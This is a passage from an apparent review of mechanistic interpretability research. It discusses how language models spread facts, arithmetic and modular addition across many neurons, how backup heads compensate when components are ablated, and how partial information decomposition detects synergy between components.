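Here f is the neuron's response, and the researchers averaged over many other names instead of using only Smith and Keith. The excess is zero if the neuron just adds evidence from the two names, and positive if it needs both. In the typical case, the neuron's own nonlinear step produced only about 23% of the excess. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers must have begun combining the names.

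The next hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each full name into a vector unlike any other name's, and that later layers look up the scrambled version. If so, a classifier should be unable to read the sport at first and then suddenly become able to. Instead, the classifier improved steadily from one layer to the next, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known athletes than for unknown combinations of names, which pure scrambling wouldn't cause. A weaker version, with scrambling and lookup mixed together, fitted the evidence better, but the researchers found it extremely hard to test.

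One neuron did have a recognisable role. It was usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to some unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links", and it explained only a small part of the lookup.

The researchers could therefore say which five layers retrieve the sport and what their inputs and outputs are, but not what the intermediate results mean or how the individual neurons combine to produce the right sport for each name.

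Google DeepMind's researchers then argued that there may be nothing more to find. In a task of pure memorisation, learning one answer doesn't help with the next. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for, for example, doesn't help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's team. General features of athletes don't help a network solve such a task, because none of the available ones predict the answer. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and so on, and there may be no shorter way to describe the neuron than to list its outputs. The researchers accept that real facts are not quite this arbitrary. The origin of a name, for instance, may be a weak clue to a person's sport, so the network might have meaningful features for such rules of thumb, though the exceptions would still have to be listed.

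This is the strongest support that these studies offer for the compression argument, but the facts themselves prevent a short description. Describing a network with one neuron for each athlete would take a list just as long. Distributing the facts across neurons makes it impossible to read one entry without the others. With one neuron per athlete, a researcher could find the neuron for Michael Jordan and check what it promotes. In Pythia, the fact about Jordan depends on many neurons that also help to retrieve facts about other people.

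### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

Arithmetic has rules, which give a network more structure to exploit. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* whether language models use those rules or memorise the answers. They studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on short problems such as "226 − 68 =", focusing on Llama3-8B.

Patching one component at a time showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model compute the answer. Keeping this circuit and mean-ablating everything else gave a faithfulness score of 0.96, on a scale where 0 is the score with every component ablated. Reducing the circuit further showed that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were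 unique to it.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the logits of numbers from 130 to 160, and a third raises the logits of numbers that end in 8. None of them alone determines the answer to 226 − 68, but 158 is the only number whose logit all three raise. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are largely independent of one another and their order doesn't matter.

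Some of the neurons respond to only one of the two numbers in the problem. They don't promote answers directly but seem to prepare information for later layers, so even this function is not simply a sum of separate contributions to the answer.

The researchers wrote a program to match neurons to heuristics. It compared the problems that activated a neuron most with the problems a heuristic should cover, and accepted a match if the overlap was above 0.6. It classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. This threshold is fairly generous, since a neuron can pass even if much of its activity doesn't fit the heuristic. The researchers therefore also ablated all the neurons for one heuristic at a time, and compared the model's accuracy on problems the heuristic applied to with its accuracy on other problems. They concluded that the heuristics together explain most of the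 model's accuracy, and already did early in training.

Later studies largely agree that a small set of neurons performs arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, ablating such neurons badly damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively intact. Researchers disagree more about whether the neurons amount to an algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts Nikankin and colleagues' account with the "Clock" algorithm proposed by Kantamneni and Tegmark in 2025, in which models add numbers by manipulating positions on a helix.

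In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the neurons a language model uses for arithmetic are organised into groups. They studied Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary addition and on questions such as "what month is six months after August?", and identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that the model uses for numbers, months, weekdays and hours alike. These neurons form separate clusters, each of which calculates one periodic feature of the sum. A feature with period 10 repeats every ten numbers and so encodes the last digit, while a feature with period 2 encodes whether the sum is odd or even. Features with longer periods, such as 50 and 100, help to distinguish numbers with the same last digit.

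For the question about August, the model adds 6 to 8, since August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 into February. To test this, the researchers took the directions that carry the sum in questions about months and patched them into unrelated addition problems. The model then gave the predicted number, such as 14, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

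A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 4 would fit both accounts. Nikankin and colleagues would describe it as applying one of many useful rules, while Feucht and colleagues would describe it as part of a system for representing sums. The second description, if it is right, is more informative because it explains why the model has these rules and predicts which others it should have. In both accounts, individual neurons contribute to addition, though none can add on its own.

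### Calculating an integral with a layer of neurons

The most complete explanation of a function shared by many neurons comes from a much smaller network. Its task is *modular addition*, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. If p is 59, then 40 + 30 gives 11, because 70 is 11 more than 59. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a circle is convenient for this because, if a full turn stands for p, a sum that goes past p wraps around to the right answer.

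In 2023, several groups worked out how small transformers use such circles. They could describe the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but they had checked what the layer did only by running it on every input. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the layer computes its outputs from its inputs. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons until it answered all 3,481 pairs of numbers correctly. They fixed its attention so that it always gave the two numbers equal weight.

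The network works as follows:

1. It places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a is at angle ka, which is the point (cos ka, sin ka). The main network in the study uses four frequencies.
2. The attention layer averages the points for a and b. On a circle with 59 equal steps, the average of the points at steps 40 and 30 lies in the direction of step 35.
3. The MLP layer doubles the angle. Doubling 35 steps gives 70, which is once round the circle and 11 steps further.
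4. The network compares the result with the point for each possible answer c, and gives the highest logit to the one that matches best.

The third step is the difficult one, because doubling an angle is not a linear operation. The neurons that do it use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron works mainly with one frequency and has its own fixed angle, or phase, φᵢ. Leaving aside a factor that is the same for all neurons with that frequency, neuron *i* calculates

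ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)]

and adds the result to the logit of each answer c with a weight proportional to cos(kc + 2φᵢ). The phase in the output weight is thus twice the phase in the input. Yip and colleagues noticed this pattern in the trained weights and realised that it turns the sum over neurons into an approximation of an integral:

Σ wᵢ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

≈ ∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

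where φ runs from −π to π. The last expression is largest when c equals a + b, give or take a multiple of 59, so it favours the right answer.

An integral is the area under a curve, and a standard way to estimate it is to cover the area with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its height is the value of the curve at φᵢ, and the neuron's weights determine its width, wᵢ. The estimate is good because the phases φᵢ are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

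Each neuron evaluates the curve at one point. No single neuron adds the two numbers, and removing one neuron should usually make the estimate only slightly worse. A neuron's contribution makes sense only as part of the whole sum, because one rectangle doesn't give the area under a curve. The layer is thus a case of organizational emergence that researchers can explain completely, or almost completely, in terms of its parts.

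The formula leaves out a common factor, |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. This factor is close to zero when a and b are almost opposite each other on a circle, because their average is then near the centre and has no clear direction. A formula without the factor explained 98% of the variation in the logits, while one with it explained only 86%, even though the account so far implies that the network should be less confident about nearly opposite pairs. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to something the account had left out, a weaker second frequency in most of the neurons, usually double the main one. Its contribution favours the right answer precisely when the factor is small.

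### Proving that the explanation works

Yip and colleagues ran the layer on every pair of numbers to see whether the integral matches, but they also wanted a guarantee that they could calculate from the weights without trying every pair. They reason that someone who understands a layer should need less work to predict its behaviour, so an explanation that can only be checked by running every input hasn't compressed anything.

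Their bound uses the fact that the curve's slope is never steeper than 2. Within a rectangle, the curve can therefore differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from φᵢ. Adding the largest possible errors gives

error ≤ 2 Σ ∫ |φ − φᵢ| dφ + Σ wᵢ |ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|.

Each integral covers the width of one neuron's rectangle. The second sum is included because the actual output phase, ψᵢ, is not exactly 2φᵢ. Neither sum contains a, b or c, so a single calculation covers every input.

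The results for the network's four frequencies are below. The researchers divided each error by the average size of the integral, so 0 would be a perfect estimate and 1 would be no better than always guessing zero.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from checking every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guaranteed limit, from the weights | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

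The computation needed to check every input grows with the number of pairs, p², multiplied by the size of the layer. Once the researchers have worked out the phases and widths, the computation needed for the guarantee grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Doubling p would quadruple the number of pairs to check, but would not by itself increase the computation needed for the guarantee.

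The guaranteed bound is much looser than the true error because it assumes that errors never cancel. In practice, overestimates in some places offset underestimates in others, but the researchers didn't know how to calculate this efficiently. The table also covers only part of the layer's calculation. ReLU(x) equals |x|/2 + x/2, and the bounds apply to the first term, because the second integrates to zero. When the researchers repeated the calculation for the whole ReLU, the best bounds were better than a guess of zero for three of the four frequencies. They don't yet have a bound for the entire network that leaves nothing out.

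The pattern was common but not universal in other networks. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, except in neurons whose output was mostly constant. When they examined each frequency in these 100 networks separately, the integral's actual errors were below 0.1 in 82% of cases.

### Whether distributed functions have short descriptions

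The modular addition network shows that a distributed function can have a short description. A full table of its outputs would contain 59 logits for each of 3,481 pairs, or 205,379 numbers. The integral account of the MLP layer uses a frequency, a phase and a width for each of 512 neurons, or roughly 1,500 numbers. If a small error is acceptable, the formula on the right-hand side of the integral can replace the whole group of neurons for each frequency, so even those numbers aren't needed.

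Arithmetic in Llama3-8B is a less extreme case. About 500,000 addition problems have an answer no greater than 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues give an approximate account of how the model solves them, using 3,200 neurons, most of which follow recognisable types of rule. This account is far shorter than a table of answers but much too long for a paragraph. If Feucht and colleagues are right about the periodic features, a shorter account may be possible.

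Recalling which sport an athlete plays also involves many neurons, but the researchers found no short description of how they do it. The number of contributors therefore doesn't determine how long an explanation has to be. The length depends more on whether the contributions follow a pattern, and training is more likely to produce one when the task has general rules.

A complete account of a language model would probably still be enormous, as Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply, because the model stores so many facts. But an account of what the model does with a fact after retrieving it can be short. Chughtai and colleagues could explain how subject heads and relation heads combine to produce "Italy" without knowing how the earlier layers had linked Italy to the Colosseum.

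### What a small network can't show

Modular addition is a favourable test case because the researchers knew exactly what function the network computed and could check their account on every possible input. The network also had no other tasks, so its neurons didn't have to serve unrelated functions. None of this holds for a large language model. Even with these advantages, Yip and colleagues describe the work as highly labour-intensive, and they think the approach will need automated tools before it has any practical use.

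Success in a small network also does not show that a large one uses the same mechanism. The mechanism sometimes carries over to slightly harder tasks. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a model that has to combine assigning values with modular addition, and the inputs to its neurons almost perfectly match the periodic form that earlier research predicted. But the model was small, and its designers had built modular addition into the task.

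Llama-3.1-8B is a better test because nobody trained it specifically for modular addition. Feucht and colleagues found that it adds months using the same base-10 addition it uses for ordinary numbers. It also represents the months as points on a circle, and a researcher who had studied only small networks might expect it to add them by going round that circle. But the circle appears at the final position only in later layers, after the model has calculated the sum. The model couldn't reliably do explicit modular arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24.

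The general approach was still useful, even though the mechanism was different. The model often gives the wrong month for questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?" The researchers patched the sum from these questions into addition problems and found that the model had calculated the correct number (30 in this example) in 63% of the interventions. Many of its mistakes therefore arise when it converts the number into a month, so anyone trying to correct them would know to look in the layers after the addition.

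## Components that compensate when others are removed

A language model sometimes still does a task almost as well after researchers remove the components that normally do it, because other components' contributions change. Interpretability researchers call this *self-repair*. It can make an important component look unimportant in an ablation test. Critics can also cite it as evidence that functions don't belong to individual components, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott did with models that still work after losing whole layers.

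### A circuit for finding the right name

The best-studied example comes from a simple task in GPT-2 small. Given a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Researchers call the task *indirect object identification* because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on 100,000 such sentences. The right name received a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

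A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that do roughly the same:

1. *Duplicate token heads* attend from the second "John" to the first and record where the earlier one was. Two induction heads supply the same information by another route.
2. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes the next group of heads attend less to "John".
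3. Three *name movers* attend mainly to "Mary" and raise the logit of that token.

To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the change affect the logits without passing through any other head. They then checked whether the name movers promote the names they attend to. In over 95% of cases, the name was among the five tokens that the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two *negative name movers* instead lower the logits of the names they attend to. The researchers speculate that this stops the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

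If the model relies on detecting repeated names, as this account of the circuit suggests, then repeating Mary's name should cause errors. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John's name instead.

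Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once to check for similar heads they had missed. The margin fell by only 5%. Other heads had started moving the name, and the researchers called the eight with the largest effect *backup name movers*. In the intact model, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly copied "John".

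A circuit can therefore reproduce a model's behaviour and still leave out components that matter. If a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone, a researcher who finds only one will get a perfect score for faithfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested for *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform about equally well after the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit, which included the backup heads, reproduced 87% of the model's margin and passed this test for randomly chosen sets of heads. But when they searched for sets that would make it fail, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09 logits.

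### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups were caused by dropout, a training method that disables parts of a network at random and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla trained without dropout. They removed one attention layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, also lowered it less. These changes were strongest at middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

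Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads while several models processed ordinary text. They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much that logit fell when they removed the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, changes elsewhere in the model have restored 0.3. They found self-repair in every model family they tested, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes a model did better without the head.

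Some of this repair comes from normalization rather than from another component taking over. Before computing the logits, a model divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. They also found small sets of MLP neurons that normally counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. They thought it unlikely that a single mechanism explained all the self-repair they saw.

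### Searching for dormant backups

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues returned to the GPT-2 circuit with a method for finding backups, which they call *conditional co-ablation*. On their prompts the intact model's margin was 2.57 logits. They removed the heads by zero ablation, separately and in groups:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
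| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The 1.9-fold excess mentioned earlier comes from the last row. If we treat the name movers as one component and the backups as another, their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30, or +0.72, which indicates redundancy. About half the margin remains when all 11 heads are removed, so the redundancy extends beyond them.

The method starts with a set of components that the researcher already knows about, here the three name movers. For every other head, it compares the effect of removing that head in two situations:

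score = size of effect with the name movers removed − size of effect with them intact

The "size" is the variance of the changes in all the tokens' logits, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities and averaged over prompts, so the researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer. A backup gets a high score because its effect grows. A head scores about zero if it is equally important in both situations or irrelevant in both.

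Gong and colleagues prove that comparing the two situations is sometimes unavoidable. Their proof uses an imaginary model whose output, leaving out constants, is

q + (1 − q) × b

Here q is 1 if the primary components are present and 0 if they are missing, and b is defined the same way for the backup. When q is 0, the output depends entirely on the backup. When q is 1, the second term is zero, so removing or slightly altering the backup doesn't change the output. The same is true of an irrelevant component that doesn't appear in the formula. So a score can't distinguish the backup from an irrelevant component if it uses only a component's activity in the intact model, the output's sensitivity to that activity, and the effect of removing that component alone.

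The proof shows that such scores can fail to detect a backup, but GPT-2's backups are not completely dormant. In the intact model, they attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt about six times as strongly as other heads do. Ranking heads by this attention alone separates the backups from the others very well, though only a researcher who already knew what a name mover does would think to try it.

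To test the new score, Gong and colleagues calculated the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen head from the rest. Guessing would give 0.5. The new score reached 0.941, against 0.665 for the best standard importance score they calculated from the intact model. Its top eight heads included four of the eight known backups. The researchers also removed 16 other groups of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth, damage and overall effect on the output. The probability averaged 0.40 for these groups, so the score was not just picking out heads that become important after any damage of that size.

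The researchers also tested whether the backups' response causes the recovery. After removing the name movers, they held the known backups at their original outputs so that the backups couldn't respond. The margin fell by another 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when they did the same to the eight heads with the highest scores.

Adding these eight heads also made the circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues compared how much losing the name movers harmed the circuit with how much it harmed the full model. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.24 with the eight heads added, and about 0.50 with eight random heads added instead. A small gap doesn't prove that the heads are the right ones, though. Choosing heads only by the size of their effect after the name movers were removed reduced the gap to 0.18, but removing those heads was a much poorer match for removing the known backups.

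The evidence from other models is weaker, because nobody has independently identified their backups. In eight of these models, Gong and colleagues removed the main induction heads and the ten other heads that scored highest. In all eight, this did more damage than removing the main induction heads and ten random heads. In five, it also did more damage than removing the next ten induction heads.

### Compensation as a counterweight that was always there

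*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) proposed that components that compensate when others are removed may be doing what they always do, rather than taking over the removed components' role.

Suppose one component adds 5 to the right answer's logit, and a later component subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds. Together they contribute 3. If a researcher removes the first component, the second has nothing to subtract, and the total falls to 0. The first component's direct contribution was 5, but removing it lowered the logit by only 3, so by Rushing and Nanda's measure the model has repaired 2 points of damage, even though the second component followed the same rule before and after the removal.

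Ahmad and colleagues studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true. Each statement had a partner that differed in one detail and had the opposite truth value. In each model, they found one or two MLP neurons that were especially important to the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin in favour of the correct verdict by 53 to 57%.

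Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these neurons carry more than half of the verdict, which is an unusually strong localization. But the figure is easy to misread because the swap replaces a signal for "true" with a signal for "false". Neurons that alone determined the verdict would therefore reverse the margin, reducing it by 200%.

The researchers also altered these neurons by degrees. They call the degree a *dose*, λ, and set the neuron's activation to

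m − (λ/2) × Δ

where m is halfway between its activations on the two statements, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original one. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, then m is 2 and Δ is −2. A dose of +1 leaves the activation at 3. A dose of 0 sets it to 2, which favours neither verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to 1, as if the statement were false.

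Every ordinary ablation also corresponds to some dose. In this example, zero ablation is a dose of −2, which gives a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement does. Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average, but the dose can be very different for individual pairs. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, some of the variation in self-repair arises because researchers have unknowingly given different prompts different doses.

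For each later component, the researchers measured its contribution to the correct verdict, E, at several doses. They did this by replacing the component's activation with its value on the partner statement, in a model where the main neurons had received the corresponding dose, and recording how much the margin fell. They found that the contribution is approximately

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the component's contribution at a dose of 0, and γ (gamma) is the effect of the main neurons' signal on that contribution. A component with a positive γ is a *relay*, which passes the signal on. One with a negative γ is a *counterweight*. For one neuron in Mistral-7B, "own" is about −0.39 and γ about −0.40. Its contribution is therefore −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at a dose of 0 and roughly zero at −1. As the main neurons' signal weakens and then reverses, this neuron stops opposing the original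 verdict.

The researchers tested 81 such directions, most of them single neurons, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. For 68 of them, γ was reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. This is evidence that the components respond to the main neurons, but it doesn't show that they respond linearly. To test that, the researchers fitted straight lines to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the results at +½ and −½. The typical error was about 9% of the range of the component's responses. Slightly curved lines predicted the results better, and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. A straight line is therefore a good approximation, though not exact, within the range of doses that the paired statements produce.

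Ahmad and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-2's name-finding circuit, using two of the three name movers as the main components. Ten heads in the published circuit come late enough to respond to them. Seven of the ten fitted the formula, all as counterweights. The strongest was a negative name mover, with a γ of −0.89, followed by a backup at −0.13. Two other backups showed no clear response. The tenth head, the other negative name mover, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled the first negative name mover.

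### Switches and straight lines

The two accounts seem to predict different responses to partial damage. A backup that works like a switch should do little until the damage reaches some threshold and then become active, while one that works like a counterweight should respond in proportion to even a small change.

Gong and colleagues' own data look more like a straight line. They scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps and measured the backups' response:

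| Share of the name movers' output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the backups' output (intact = 1) | 1.000 | 1.038 | 1.077 | 1.114 | 1.150 |
| Average further loss from removing one backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

Each step adds almost the same amount, with no sign of a threshold. But these amounts are averages over many prompts and eight heads. The average could look straight even if each head had a threshold, provided the thresholds differed between heads or prompts. Ahmad and colleagues also averaged over prompts at each dose, so their results have the same weakness.

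*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that components oppose one another in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had just added to the stream. When the researchers changed the strength of the earlier layer's contribution, the correction changed roughly in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues describe this kind of standing opposition, but Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

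The two accounts are mostly compatible. In the imaginary model from Gong and colleagues' proof, let q take any value between 0 and 1, so that the primary components can be partly removed. The effect of removing the backup is then 1 − q. If q is the dose, this is a straight line with "own" equal to 1 and γ equal to −1. The backup therefore fits Ahmad and colleagues' formula exactly, even though it has no effect in the intact model. "Dormant" describes the line's height at one point, while γ is its slope. The accounts conflict only over components that don't respond to ordinary variation in the signal and become active only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out such components.

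The two methods also detect different kinds of compensation. Gong and colleagues look for heads whose effects grow, so a head whose opposition only weakens gets a negative score. Weakening opposition seems to matter a good deal in GPT-2. When they removed the name movers, the eight backups' total direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The total for all the other remaining heads, which include the negative name movers, rose by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39, so the backups supplied only about half of the compensation from attention heads.

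The two studies may actually disagree about one head, head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish its γ from zero. But they altered only two of the three name movers and measured the head's total effect rather than its direct contribution, so the results may still be consistent.

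### What compensation implies for explanation by parts

McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for an output, the one that acts in the intact network or the one that would compensate if the first were removed. The answer depends on what the researcher wants to know. A hospital's lights run on mains electricity even if a generator would start in a power cut. Similarly, in the intact GPT-2, the three name movers directly contribute 2.52 logits to the margin and the backups contribute 0.57, regardless of what happens when the name movers are removed.

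If some heads are backups, their function depends on context, since they move the name when the name movers are missing. This fits Burnston's contextual decomposition, and researchers can define the context by the state of the name movers rather than by what the backups do. A critic could fairly object that no prompt removes three heads from the network, so a role that appears only in a damaged network isn't a function of the working one. Wang and colleagues found that half of the backups behaved quite differently in the intact model, which supports this objection.

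The objection is weaker for counterweights, because a counterweight follows the same rule before and after an ablation. The account also explains why a component's direct contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. In the example where one component adds 5 and another subtracts 40% of it, both 5 and 3 are correct measurements. The first component's direct contribution is 5, but removing it lowers the total by only 3 because the counterweight no longer subtracts 2.

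Researchers can identify a counterweight's role, measure it and use it to make predictions, although holists are right that nobody can describe that role without mentioning the component it opposes. Ahmad and colleagues estimated from the weights alone which components would respond most strongly to the main neurons. Their estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.55 and 0.82 with the measured strengths in the four models, but they couldn't tell from the weights whether a component would be a counterweight or a relay.

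The harder problem for defenders is that much remains unexplained. Even in GPT-2, a small model, on a simple task, half of the margin remains after all 11 known name movers and backups are removed. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from two tasks in which the model chooses between two answers, so a single number can describe the signal. In ordinary text, a head may carry several signals at once, and there is usually no partner sentence to define the dose. Nobody has yet shown that counterweights explain the uneven self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured in ordinary text.

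## Information that components hold only together

Several components can together determine an answer even when none of them alone gives any information about it. Holists get more support from this arrangement than from backups, which make a function hard to locate because more than one component can perform it. Researchers look for such cases with *partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer introduced in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010).

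### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The standard example is exclusive-or, a function of two bits that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a separate fair coin toss decides each input. Learning either input alone leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, but learning both determines it.

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. In exclusive-or, each input alone gives 0 bits of information about the output, and the two together give 1 bit.

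Williams and Beer divide the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, give about a target, Y, into four parts. Some is *unique* to X₁, some is unique to X₂, some is *redundant* (either source gives it) and some is *synergistic* (only the two together give it). None of the parts can be negative, and they have to satisfy three equations:

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

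I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

For exclusive-or, both sides of the first two equations are zero, so the whole bit must be synergistic. Most cases are mixed. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) gives an example in which the target is three coin tosses. One source contains the first toss, the second toss and a scrambled version of the third. The other contains the second toss and the key that unscrambles the third. The first toss is therefore unique information, the second is redundant and the third is synergistic.

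In general, three equations can't determine four unknowns, so researchers need a separate definition of one part. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about each possible outcome, then averaging over outcomes. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this doesn't fully capture the idea of redundancy. If the target is two separate coin tosses and each source reports one of them, then intuitively each source has one unique bit. But each source also gives one bit about every outcome, so by this definition one bit is redundant, none is unique, and the remaining bit has to be synergistic. Researchers have proposed many alternative definitions. According to Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, these give different results on concrete examples, and some of the properties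 that people want from a definition are inconsistent with one another.

Synergy in this sense describes what an observer could learn from the components' activity, whereas the synergy defined earlier by ablation scores describes the effect of removing them. Components can have one kind without the other. Suppose heads A and B each add 3 to a total when the right answer is "yes" and nothing otherwise, and the network outputs "yes" only if the total is above 5. An observer can tell the right answer from either head alone, so the information is redundant. But removing either head makes the network always output "no", so the heads are synergistic in their effects. Conversely, an observer might be able to infer a fact only by looking at two heads together, but if no later layer uses that fact, removing the heads would not change the output.

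### A synergistic core in language models

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, reported a search for informational synergy inside language models. They studied attention heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In DeepSeek V2 Lite they studied experts instead, which are alternative blocks of neurons of which the model uses only some for each token. The method had four steps:

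1. They gave each model 60 prompts, ten for each of six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue. The model generated 100 tokens in response to each.
2. At every token they recorded the size of each head's output, meaning the length of the vector. This reduced each head to a series of 100 numbers per prompt.
3. For every pair of heads, they estimated how much the two current sizes reveal about the two sizes at the next token. An extension of partial information decomposition splits this into 16 parts, of which they used two. "Synergy" was information that only the pair held at both times, and "redundancy" was information that each head held at both times.
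4. They averaged the results over all the pairs that included a given head, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were the most redundant. The experts in DeepSeek followed the same pattern. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a "synergistic core", a term from research that found a similar division in the human brain. In snapshots of Pythia-1B from different stages of training, the pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

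The researchers then tested whether these heads matter by ablating heads from most to least synergistic. This changed the models' predictions more than ablating them in random order. They also added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads, which reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, much more than adding noise to random heads did. Adding noise to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least.

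Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained a small language model for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, updating the most synergistic half gave the best results. Over five runs of each kind, it outperformed updating a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, and updating the most redundant half by about 5.0. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation, which could use any part of the network, while reinforcement learning encourages general methods. But they used a different dataset for each kind of training, so the training method may not fully explain the difference.

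Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used the same measure and found the same arrangement of heads in five models, though they used only ten mathematics questions. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell most when they ablated the most synergistic heads, less when they ablated random heads, and least when they ablated the most redundant heads. The pattern across depth was less sharp for MLP layers alone, where synergy rose gradually instead of peaking in the middle layers.

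### Sizes, pairs and middle layers

These results show that the measure identifies heads that matter for mathematics, but they give much less support to the idea that the heads hold an answer jointly, as the inputs to exclusive-or do.

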